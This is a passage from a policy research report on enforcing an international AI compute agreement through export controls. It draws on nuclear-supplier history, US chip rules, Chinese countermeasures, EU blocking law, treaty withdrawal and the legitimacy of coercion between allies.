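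In December 1975 SGN told a South Korean official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted that the plant was purely for peaceful use. South Korea cancelled the purchase the following month. Burr emphasises American pressure, while Choi and Lee give more weight to Seoul's realisation that France would not fulfil the contract. The two explanations are compatible, since South Korea had resisted American demands for months while it still expected SGN to deliver. Some weapons-related activity continued after 1976, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, so Park remained interested in a bomb after the French sale ended.

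#### Pakistan

Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so safeguards on the French plant would have left the rest of the country's nuclear programme uninspected. The 1975 guidelines did not apply to the sale because Kissinger had promised they would not affect existing contracts. France said it had strengthened the plant's safeguards, but the United States wanted the sale stopped.

In 1976 Congress passed a law threatening to end most American aid to countries that imported reprocessing equipment without accepting strict conditions, including safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. That August, Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. In December France announced that it would authorise no new exports of reprocessing plants until further notice, but this did not cover the Pakistani contract. British officials thought in January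 1977 that France had done all it could to show it was willing to cancel. As with South Korea, France seems to have hoped the buyer would withdraw, but Pakistan refused to.

Stewart reports that France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the contract. France apparently did not formally withdraw until later, since Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, announced the withdrawal only in August 1978. By then SGN had delivered much of the design information.

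France had denied Pakistan a complete plant, but Pakistan was already pursuing another route to a bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and he bought parts through its suppliers. Many of these parts had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the trigger list. One example was the inverter, which controls the electricity supply to a motor.

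The Nuclear Suppliers Group could have discussed inverters, but it held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. France had opposed further meetings, partly because developing countries already suspected the group of being a cartel. The Carter administration had also turned to a separate study of reprocessing. Britain therefore had to ask France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States individually to stop exporting inverters to Pakistan. An AI export group could have the same problem if one member could block updates to its list of controlled chips and tools.

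### Full-scope safeguards in 1992

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War strengthened support for tighter export rules. By March 1991 France had told other governments that it was ready to require full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering its position on the NPT. In June it announced that it would join. The Cold War had ended, and staying outside the treaty was making it harder for France to promote disarmament in the Middle East and elsewhere.

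The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Members could still honour existing contracts and make exceptions for safety. France acceded to the NPT four months later, on 3 August. The dates show that France's announced intention to join was enough for the Warsaw agreement, though Stewart suggests that French membership of the treaty made the agreement straightforward.

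By acceding to the treaty, France made Bérard's promise a legal duty. It could now abandon the treaty's limits on nuclear exports only by giving three months' notice of withdrawal or by breaking the treaty. It also accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty requires exporters to ensure safeguards on the goods they supply, but its text does not expressly make inspection of the buyer's whole programme a condition of every sale. France had accepted that stricter condition through the group's non-binding guidelines.

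France kept its weapons, as the NPT allowed, and continued testing them until January 1996.

### A Dutch declaration and a US rule

If other states concluded an AI agreement, the Netherlands could follow France's example and declare that it would treat exports as if it had ratified the agreement. If ASML applied to sell a lithography machine to a non-party, Dutch officials would refuse the licence under Dutch law. ASML would not have to choose between its own government and Washington, and Dutch investigators would have a reason to look for hidden sales.

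A US rule that the Dutch government had not accepted might also stop the sale, but Dutch officials would not have promised to support it and could treat ASML as France treated Dresser-France in 1982. The same applies to SK Hynix and the South Korean government. The French case therefore provides little evidence of how well US rules would work without an ally's consent, because France chose to take part and its own government restrained SGN.

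To get France's cooperation, Kissinger also had to accept decisions by consensus and exempt existing contracts, and the group did not adopt a common rule on full-scope safeguards until more than 16 years after its first guidelines. BIS can write a stricter rule without making such concessions to foreign governments. Avoiding a long delay could matter a great deal for AI chips, which are useful for only a few years. However, France might never have joined the London talks if Washington had tried to impose the guidelines on it.

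Like CoCom, the French case is a precedent only for denying goods to outsiders. France could follow the export rules without reducing its own arsenal, whereas the proposal by Scher and colleagues would also limit AI training at home.

South Korea's experience is more relevant to those domestic duties. It had to accept inspections of its nuclear programme, and it ratified the NPT partly to obtain a Canadian reactor. Access to technology can therefore help persuade a government to ratify. But South Korea signed the contract for the French plant in the month it ratified, while its secret weapons programme was still running, so other governments could not assume that ratification had changed its plans.

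## How long US control over foreign producers would last

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want an agreement that could last for decades. The United States has applied a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to Huawei's chips only since 2020, so there is little experience of how long such control can last. The United States could lose that control if a president relaxes the rules, foreign producers stop needing American technology, or another government forbids or punishes compliance. Most of the evidence comes from controls on China, so applying it to an AI agreement is a projection.

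### Chips, software and affiliates

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the US government relaxed four controls on China, three of which it had introduced weeks or months earlier.

| Subject | Tighter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 chips | April 2025: licence required | July 2025: government promises to grant licences |
| Chip-design software | May 2025: licence required | July 2025: requirement dropped |
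| Affiliates of listed firms | September 2025: restrictions extended to them | November 2025: extension suspended |
| Nvidia's H200 chips | Before January 2026: presumption of denial | January 2026: case-by-case review |

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier US limits. In August 2025, it agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell the faster H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month.

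Pillsbury explains that the new policy applied only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States first, where a 25 percent tariff applied. BIS would still presume denial if Nvidia shipped the same chip directly from Taiwan to China. BIS adopted the policy without having to change the scope of any FDPR, so it can allow much more trade while leaving a rule in the regulations.

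The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than the 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors Huawei was reportedly making that year. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing had also told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, according to *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), so Chinese policy was an obstacle as well as US policy.

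The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of an export control becoming part of a trade bargain. BIS wrote it to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. If two listed firms own 30 and 20 percent of a third company, the rule covers that company because their stakes total 50 percent. If an FDPR applies to either owner, it applies to the third company too, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The United States suspended the rule after six weeks in exchange for China suspending new mineral controls.

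On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension of its 50% Rule through 10 January 2027, to match the trade truce. The rule will return after that unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says the rule's start may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. Other parties to an AI agreement would have reason to fear that the US might trade away the controls they relied on.

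US policy can also tighten suddenly. BIS issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The London think tank Chatham House called recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a view that had plenty of support even without the November rule. Chatham House thinks this inconsistency makes planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

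Some controls have lasted. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei has survived two changes of president, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China. These controls have had strong support in both parties, which an AI agreement might lack, especially if it also limited American companies.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress could make some reversals harder. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the original AI Overwatch Act would require licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern and let Congress block sales through a process modelled on its review of major arms sales. In January 2026, a House committee approved a version that would require officials to send Congress a certification 30 days before BIS approved a licence. This might only delay a determined president, since presidents can veto resolutions against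 arms sales and Congress has never blocked a sale that way.

Later versions were stricter. According to Eastland, the act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the updated ban as permanent. Either version would remove BIS's discretion over the most advanced chips, though BIS could apparently still license some less advanced ones.

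On 4 December 2026 the act was still pending in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act. The administration had helped with the text but had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill, so the act could still fail.

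Even if it passed, the act would be a poor fit for an AI agreement that included China. The MIRI draft would let chips move fairly freely between parties, but the act would keep the best ones from China whatever China had agreed to. Congress would have to amend it before Washington could treat China like other parties. The act also would not stop a president from relaxing controls on a non-party that was not a country of concern. The MATCH Act would leave less discretion over chipmaking equipment, but it would expire after five years.

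### Chinese tools and chips

US control would also weaken as Chinese toolmakers improved. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. At that pace, it would pass half by about 2034. This projection is crude, and the overall share doesn't show China's weakness in lithography, but a decades-long agreement could not rely on Chinese plants continuing to need foreign tools.

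Chinese plants have also bought many foreign lithography machines. By one estimate they have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. A new export ban would not remove any of these machines or the stockpiles at CXMT and YMTC.

China still makes advanced chips inefficiently with DUV machines. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that only about 40 percent of the resulting chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. At that rate, a Chinese plant would need twice as many wafers and twice as much time on its lithography machines to match a leading plant's output. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot make features any smaller with the tools they have.

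Output has grown despite low yields. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman who opposes the new export bills, blames US controls for giving Chinese suppliers an opening. The controls probably explain part of the growth, but demand for AI chips has also risen everywhere.

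The November 2026 rule may increase demand for Chinese chips further. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that SMIC shares rose as much as 9 percent after the rule appeared. Investors evidently expected some of the demand for rented computing power to move to chips made in China.

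### Designing out American technology

Companies in allied countries could also try to free their products from US rules, as satellite makers did. In 1998 Congress placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing "ITAR-free" satellites without American components. Congress did not allow looser controls until January 2013, which gave foreign companies more than a decade to find other suppliers.

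A chipmaking toolmaker would have a harder task, because the US rules also cover how a product is made. Suppose a Japanese company wanted to sell a deposition machine to a restricted plant without a US licence, and had lost BIS's exemption for exports from Japan. It would need to do four things:

1. Replace enough controlled American parts to bring their share of the machine's value down to 25 percent.
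2. Remove the American chips for which BIS has set a zero threshold.
3. Redesign anything that was the direct product of the specified US technology or software.
4. Find chips for the controller from a plant with no qualifying US tools, and be able to prove it, because BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one.

The fourth step would probably be the hardest. A controller can use fairly simple chips, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. But many Chinese plants have bought American tools. The Japanese company would have to find a plant that had replaced all its essential American equipment, and that plant would face the same problem with its own suppliers.

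Some products would be harder to free from US control than others. A Japanese DUV machine could use a laser from Gigaphoton, which is also Japanese. ASML's EUV machines depend on light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, and no other company sells a comparable source for mass production. A Korean company designing AI chips would have to replace American design software. Its foundry would have to replace American production tools, as would the Korean plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC and Samsung rely heavily on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, according to Liu's *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (2025). Changing a tool can mean adjusting the steps around it and testing the chips again, so a plant would have good reason to replace its tools gradually.

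If a plant removed all the relevant US technology, its chips would fall outside the product scope of every FDPR, even if BIS extended a rule's destination scope to every country. The de minimis rule would not cover them either if they contained no controlled American parts. The US government might still use sanctions or import bans against the manufacturer, but it would need other legal powers to do so.

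The US could lose its influence over foreign producers well before its legal authority over them ended. A Chinese plant could remain covered by an FDPR for as long as it used an essential American etching tool. But once the plant could get new tools and spare parts elsewhere, its owner would have little reason to obey BIS. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been produced in violation of US rules, and that using them anywhere could lead to penalties. Huawei has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI processors in China since then.

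Chatham House also argues against relying on chips because developers can get more from the same hardware by improving their algorithms. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite limited computing power. Such improvements would weaken a treaty's limits on chips as well as US export controls, so a treaty would need a way to lower its thresholds.

### China's rules against compliance

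China has made it legally risky for companies to follow some foreign restrictions. In April 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 834 on supply-chain security and Decree 835 on "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* explains that Decree 835 lets the justice ministry order everyone in China not to comply with a foreign measure. The government can put foreign companies that help implement the measure on a "Malicious Entity List", then freeze their assets, fine them or restrict their trade. Chinese companies that lose business can sue for damages.

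Suppose the justice ministry applied Decree 835 to the US controls on HBM. If SK Hynix refused a Chinese company's order because BIS had denied a licence, the customer could try to sue in China. The decree leaves the courts' jurisdiction over foreign defendants unclear, according to Mondaq, but SK Hynix has assets there that it could lose. According to Bernstein figures cited by Liu, it makes about 35 percent of its DRAM, the memory used in HBM, in China. Those plants need American equipment, so SK Hynix could also lose them if it disobeyed BIS.

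Decree 834 could make US rules harder to carry out even without such an order. It restricts collecting supply-chain information in China where doing so breaks other Chinese laws. The Affiliates Rule would require suppliers to check who owned a Chinese customer, and they would have to be careful about how they gathered that information. The decree could also expose foreign companies to countermeasures if they ended contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*.

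China has started to use these powers, though not yet in a case that would test the chip controls directly. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry issued its first order under older blocking rules, telling companies not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese firms. That month the justice ministry also used Decree 835 against an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). The foreign ministry called BIS's November rule "long-arm jurisdiction" when it was issued, as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports. China may be reluctant to force TSMC or SK Hynix to choose between the US and China while Chinese companies still need their products.

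### Rare earths as leverage

China's control of minerals has probably influenced US policy more than its blocking laws have. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic products. In October it announced much wider controls, which would also have covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. A lithography machine worth 60 million euros would reach that threshold with 60,000 euros of rare earths, while the normal US de minimis rule would allow it to contain 15 million euros of controlled American parts.

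China announced the wider controls ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in which both governments suspended their new measures. The timing is good evidence that mineral controls can make Washington retreat. It is not conclusive, because Trump had also threatened a 100 percent tariff and China gave up something in return.

China can restore this pressure quickly. It extended its suspension of the October controls only until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended, until 27 January, a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but its general licensing requirements remain in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China introduced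 that ban in December 2024, soon after BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM.

If China stayed outside an AI agreement, it could use similar controls to punish the Netherlands or South Korea for following US rules. If it joined, it would have less reason to punish companies for denying chips to non-parties, but it could still use minerals as leverage in other disputes.

### What the EU Blocking Statute covers

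The European Union also has a law against complying with foreign restrictions, the 1996 Blocking Statute, but it applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU has used it against US sanctions on Cuba and, from 2018, Iran. The annex does not list the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the US chip controls, so the statute does not prevent ASML from obeying an FDPR.

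The EU's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and lets them recover damages caused by those laws. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests or those of the EU. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the evidence suggests a company ended a contract to comply with a listed law, the company may have to show that it had another reason.

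The Commission could add US chip controls to the statute's annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. It has already joined the Dutch government in opposing the MATCH Act. But the statute did little to keep European companies in Iran. The oil company Total, for example, left a large gas project there in 2018 rather than risk its access to American finance. ASML would face a similar choice, since it needs American parts. A direct government order might have more effect, as France's did in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

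### Would treaty duties last longer?

States can also leave treaties. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the MIRI draft would require 12 months. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each time after six months' notice and without Congress voting to approve it. An AI agreement would therefore not protect other countries from a new US president who decided to withdraw.

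A notice period would still give them more warning than BIS does. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule 11 days after Trump and Xi met. With a year's notice, the remaining parties could stop sending chips to the departing country and check how many it already had. But in that year, the 2,000 Korean chips in the earlier example could complete about 26 training runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling. The draft tries to prevent this by making a departing state give up its larger clusters before it leaves, though a government that had decided to quit might refuse.

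Domestic law could slow a withdrawal further. The Dutch constitution requires parliament's approval before the government can renounce a treaty, and repealing any Dutch statute that implemented it would normally require a separate act. The protection would be weaker if the Netherlands implemented the treaty through ministerial regulations, as it does with its current equipment controls. A minister could then change the rules almost as quickly as BIS can, although doing so would breach the treaty while the Netherlands remained a party.

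Dutch, Japanese and Korean duties under the treaty would also continue after an American withdrawal. The three governments might not want to stay in the treaty for long without the United States, but each would have to decide separately whether to leave.

The United States could narrow the gap by promising in the treaty to keep its restrictions on exports to non-parties. If it then suspended a rule in exchange for minerals, it would break its promise to every other party, and they could respond under the treaty. The promise would have to cover licensing policy as well as the scope of the FDPRs, because BIS could otherwise keep the rules in place and approve most license applications, as it began to do with the H200. Congress could reinforce the promise with a statute requiring BIS to deny applications for exports to non-parties while the treaty was in force.

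Such a promise would make US policy more predictable, but a president could still withdraw from the treaty, and a later act of Congress could override it in American courts. The promise also would not extend the EAR to a plant that uses no relevant US technology, or excuse a Korean company from obeying a Chinese order. If China were a party, the treaty could bar it from using its blocking rules against the agreement's export controls. If US rules did not reach a plant, the country where it was located would have to impose the controls.

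## Whether US coercion undermines an agreement's legitimacy

If US rules don't reach a plant, its own government has to impose the controls, and it may refuse if it thinks Washington forced the agreement on it. Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on whether the United States has legal jurisdiction over the foreign company, and whether a government's consent is legally valid if given under economic pressure. It also depends on whether the affected countries have good reason to accept the arrangement. A US export rule might be lawful but unfair, and a treaty might bind South Korea even if its government resented signing it.

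No government has had to answer these questions for an AI agreement. The closest evidence comes from Europe's 2026 dispute with Washington over chipmaking machines and from older treaties.

### Four grounds for jurisdiction

International lawyers separate the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. BIS cannot send officers to seize a machine at ASML's factory without Dutch permission, but states have more freedom to make laws about events abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state could make such laws unless international law prohibited it. Many lawyers now expect a genuine connection, usually one of four kinds, between the state and whatever it regulates.

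| Principle | What a state may regulate | A Dutch machine shipped from the Netherlands to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Conduct on its own territory | No US jurisdiction, because the sale and shipment happen elsewhere |
| Nationality | Its citizens and companies anywhere | No US jurisdiction over ASML, though possibly over an American engineer |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with substantial effects on its territory | Uncertain, because any harm depends on what the buyer does later |
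| Protective | Foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions | The best US argument, though states have mostly used it against acts such as espionage and counterfeiting |

European governments apply some of their own laws to conduct abroad, so they cannot object to every extraterritorial law. In a 2017 competition case against Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of the effects principle, under which EU competition law can apply to foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. Exporting a lithography machine to a chip plant would have a less immediate effect on the United States. The plant would have to make AI chips, a developer would have to train a dangerous model on them, and the harm would have to spread to America.

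The protective principle avoids that difficulty but has no obvious limit. If the United States could regulate any Dutch export it considered a threat, China could use the same principle to forbid ASML from supplying Intel.

The FDPRs base jurisdiction on where a product's technology came from, which is not one of the four principles. A defender could say that the American tool was under US jurisdiction when it left the country and that its buyer knew the conditions. This argument is reasonable for SK Hynix, which buys American tools itself, but much weaker for a Dutch toolmaker whose machine contains a chip made with an American tool, because the toolmaker never dealt with the American supplier. European governments and the Dutch court in the Sensor case rejected jurisdiction based on technology in 1982. Washington has also objected to similar reasoning. When China claimed control in October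 2025 over foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called it a "global supply-chain power grab".

The United States has a stronger legal case for withholding its own goods than for telling foreign companies where to sell theirs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it. It also held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. The United States has similar treaties with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but they contain security exceptions. It could therefore probably stop sending parts to ASML lawfully, even if it had no right to tell ASML where to sell. ASML might feel the same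 pressure either way, but Dutch judges and ministers would have less reason to resist a refusal to supply than a foreign order.

### Consent under economic pressure

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. If the United States and China agreed to cap HBM production, the cap would therefore not bind South Korea, and SK Hynix's compliance with a BIS rule enforcing the cap would not amount to South Korea's consent. But Article 34 would not stop the two powers from restricting their own trade with South Korea until it joined.

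Suppose South Korea ratified because it feared losing access to Nvidia's chips. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the Convention, 19 countries proposed extending the article to economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that states could then escape almost any unwelcome treaty by claiming they were pressured to sign. The 19 withdrew their proposal, and the conference adopted a declaration condemning such pressure, which did not change the article. The United States never ratified the Convention but treats much of it as customary law.

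South Korea's ratification would therefore almost certainly be valid. So would ratification by a government trying to avoid tariffs or the loss of American weapons and intelligence, which CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* mentions as possible allied fears. But Article 52 would apply if a government ever signed because of a threat to invade, and CSIS notes that President Trump has made recurring threats to invade a NATO ally.

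An agreement can be legally valid even if the pressure behind it was wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a threat coerces someone if it is wrongful and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. On this view, refusing to sell South Korea more American AI chips looks like hard bargaining, since Seoul has no general right to buy them. Blocking the sale of memory chips that a Korean company made in South Korea is closer to coercion, because Seoul can reasonably say that the decision is its own to make. Washington could more credibly say that South Korea had consented if it used American chips as leverage instead.

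### Buchanan and Keohane's tests

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane ask when an international institution has a right to rule. They mean that the institution is justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and that those subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply apart from fear or immediate advantage. An institution can meet their standard without being fully just, because countries that disagree about justice still need to cooperate. They argue that state consent is not enough, partly because powerful states can make the consequences of refusing too severe for weak ones.

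On their account, a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. Outsiders need enough information to judge whether it does so, and a way to contest its decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so their account doesn't quite fit a single government's export office. But if the United States and China made an AI agreement and BIS enforced it against Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies, the combined arrangement would work much like a global institution for those companies' home countries.

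Using US export rules in place of allied ratification would fail the consent test from the start, because three democracies would not have agreed to anything. CSIS argues that changes to allied export controls require democratic consent. It exaggerates the legal obstacle by claiming that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, since both did so by ministerial regulation in 2023. Its political point is still good, because a minister's decision to require an export license for another machine is weak consent to inspectors and limits on AI training.

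The human rights test would be easy to pass if BIS denied only AI chips and the tools to make them. It would be harder to pass if BIS also denied the ordinary 28-nanometre chips that the MIRI draft covers, because a country short of chips for medical equipment would have a serious complaint.

The benefits of US rules would depend on timing, so the same rule could be legitimate as a stopgap but illegitimate five years later. If allied parliaments needed two years to ratify, US rules would be better than nothing in the meantime. Once ratification became feasible, a treaty with local enforcement and inspections would probably do more good, and BIS would have a weaker case for keeping its rules.

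BIS does badly on openness. It can write rules without public comment and keep licensing records confidential, and Congress has exempted most of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. If BIS refused a licence to ASML and granted one to an American competitor, the Dutch government might never learn why.

### "Agreed, not imposed"

The MATCH Act would apply US rules to allied toolmakers if their governments did not match American controls. Dutch objections to it concern who decides export policy as well as lost sales. In written answers to parliament in May, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, accepted that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology were a security risk, but said each country was responsible for its own export law (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). Dutch policy doesn't single out countries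 and judges each application on its merits. He added that export control is not an export ban. Bermingham reported in the South China Morning Post that the Netherlands also lodged an official objection in Washington.

Sjoerdsma went to Washington on 23 June to meet the commerce secretary and members of Congress. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes him saying that keeping sensitive technology from dangerous users "must happen on a voluntary basis", and he objected to "coercion across borders". His language was stronger by November, when, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), he called the restrictions "far, far too" extensive and wanted the EU to examine quickly how it could protect itself.

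He also complained of a double standard, telling parliament that it "doesn't add up" for Washington to impose new restrictions on allies while very advanced American AI chips went to China. According to IO+, the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis and the German MEP Bernd Lange argued similarly that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology.

The complaint is partly right. American toolmakers already face tighter limits in China than ASML does, and dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* reports that the bill's sponsors want to end that disadvantage as well as Chinese military use of the technology. The bill would therefore make the treatment of toolmakers more equal, but US policy would still be stricter on machines than on chips. That difference could be defended because machines stay useful for longer, but the administration's fee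 on some chip sales makes it harder to present the policy as based purely on danger.

Congress and the administration are also pursuing different policies, since Congress has been considering a ban on selling China the best chips. Sjoerdsma's complaint is therefore fairer as a criticism of US policy as a whole than of the MATCH Act's supporters. Under Buchanan and Keohane's tests, the whole policy has to match its stated goals.

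EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, with Greer joining by video. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* quotes the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that he also wanted to avoid "any sense of imposition" between close allies, and that Greer was willing to keep talking. Šefčovič defended Europe's controls by saying there had been no leakage. That may be true of goods Europe already restricts, but it doesn't answer Washington's complaint that European rules still allow sales and servicing that American rules forbid.

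Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting, according to POLITICO reporting cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies.

France raised the possibility of retaliation. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but promised not to react impulsively, according to Bloomberg's *France Joins the Dutch in Opposing Proposed US Export Curbs*. One option is the EU's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, which applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. A deadline for changing Dutch export law would seem to fit that definition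 closely.

Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, sees the bill as a break with Wassenaar's voluntary approach. He points out that BIS justified its December 2024 exemption for the Netherlands and Japan on the grounds that they could impose such controls themselves. The Dutch can fairly ask what had changed. US officials would presumably answer that the Netherlands had the power but had not used it enough, especially on servicing.

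Some of these objections would be weaker under an AI agreement. If China were a party, ASML could keep many of its Chinese customers, subject to the agreement's limits. The question of who decides would remain. Even a willing Dutch government might have to change its case-by-case policy, because an agreement like the MIRI draft would set a presumption of denial for exports to every non-party.

### Pressure in the face of a shared danger

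If Scher and colleagues are right about the risk of extinction, a country that supplies developers outside the agreement endangers everyone, including its own citizens, and sovereignty is a poor reason to let it continue. Governments already accept limits on what a state may do when its actions could seriously harm its neighbours.

International law gives some idea of how demanding this argument should be. A state can plead necessity for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work in 1989 on a dam project with Czechoslovakia, citing environmental risks. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but it found the danger too uncertain and distant and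 thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

By that standard, Washington would struggle to justify threats against a Dutch government that already controlled exports of most advanced machines and was willing to negotiate. It would have a much stronger case against a government that delayed for years while its companies supplied AI hardware to a non-party. The case would also depend on evidence that other governments could examine, since many of them do not share Scher and colleagues' fears.

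The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers another way to defend American leadership. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. The Netherlands has reason to keep AI hardware from dangerous buyers, and an authority with better intelligence could help it do that. A technical body with inspectors might well be such an authority. BIS is a less reliable guide because it also has other aims, and the United States has suspended one BIS rule in exchange for Chinese mineral concessions.

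A shared danger would also justify limits on American companies. The US government could hardly argue that the risk was serious enough to block a Dutch sale but not a comparable American training run.

### Unequal obligations in the NPT

Defenders of US pressure can point out that about 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. A treaty evidently doesn't have to treat states equally to be widely accepted.

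But those states ratified the NPT, even if some did so under pressure. They received a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and most gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. They also had a chance to reconsider when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, and its parties extended it indefinitely. The Netherlands would have none of these opportunities if BIS simply applied an AI agreement to ASML.

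Resentment has persisted even so. Review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and 122 countries voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The NPT can survive such disputes partly because most of its members don't want to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would depend on the continuing work of the countries it treated unequally, since nobody else can replace ASML's machines or most of South Korea's HBM.

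### Trade with outsiders under the Montreal Protocol

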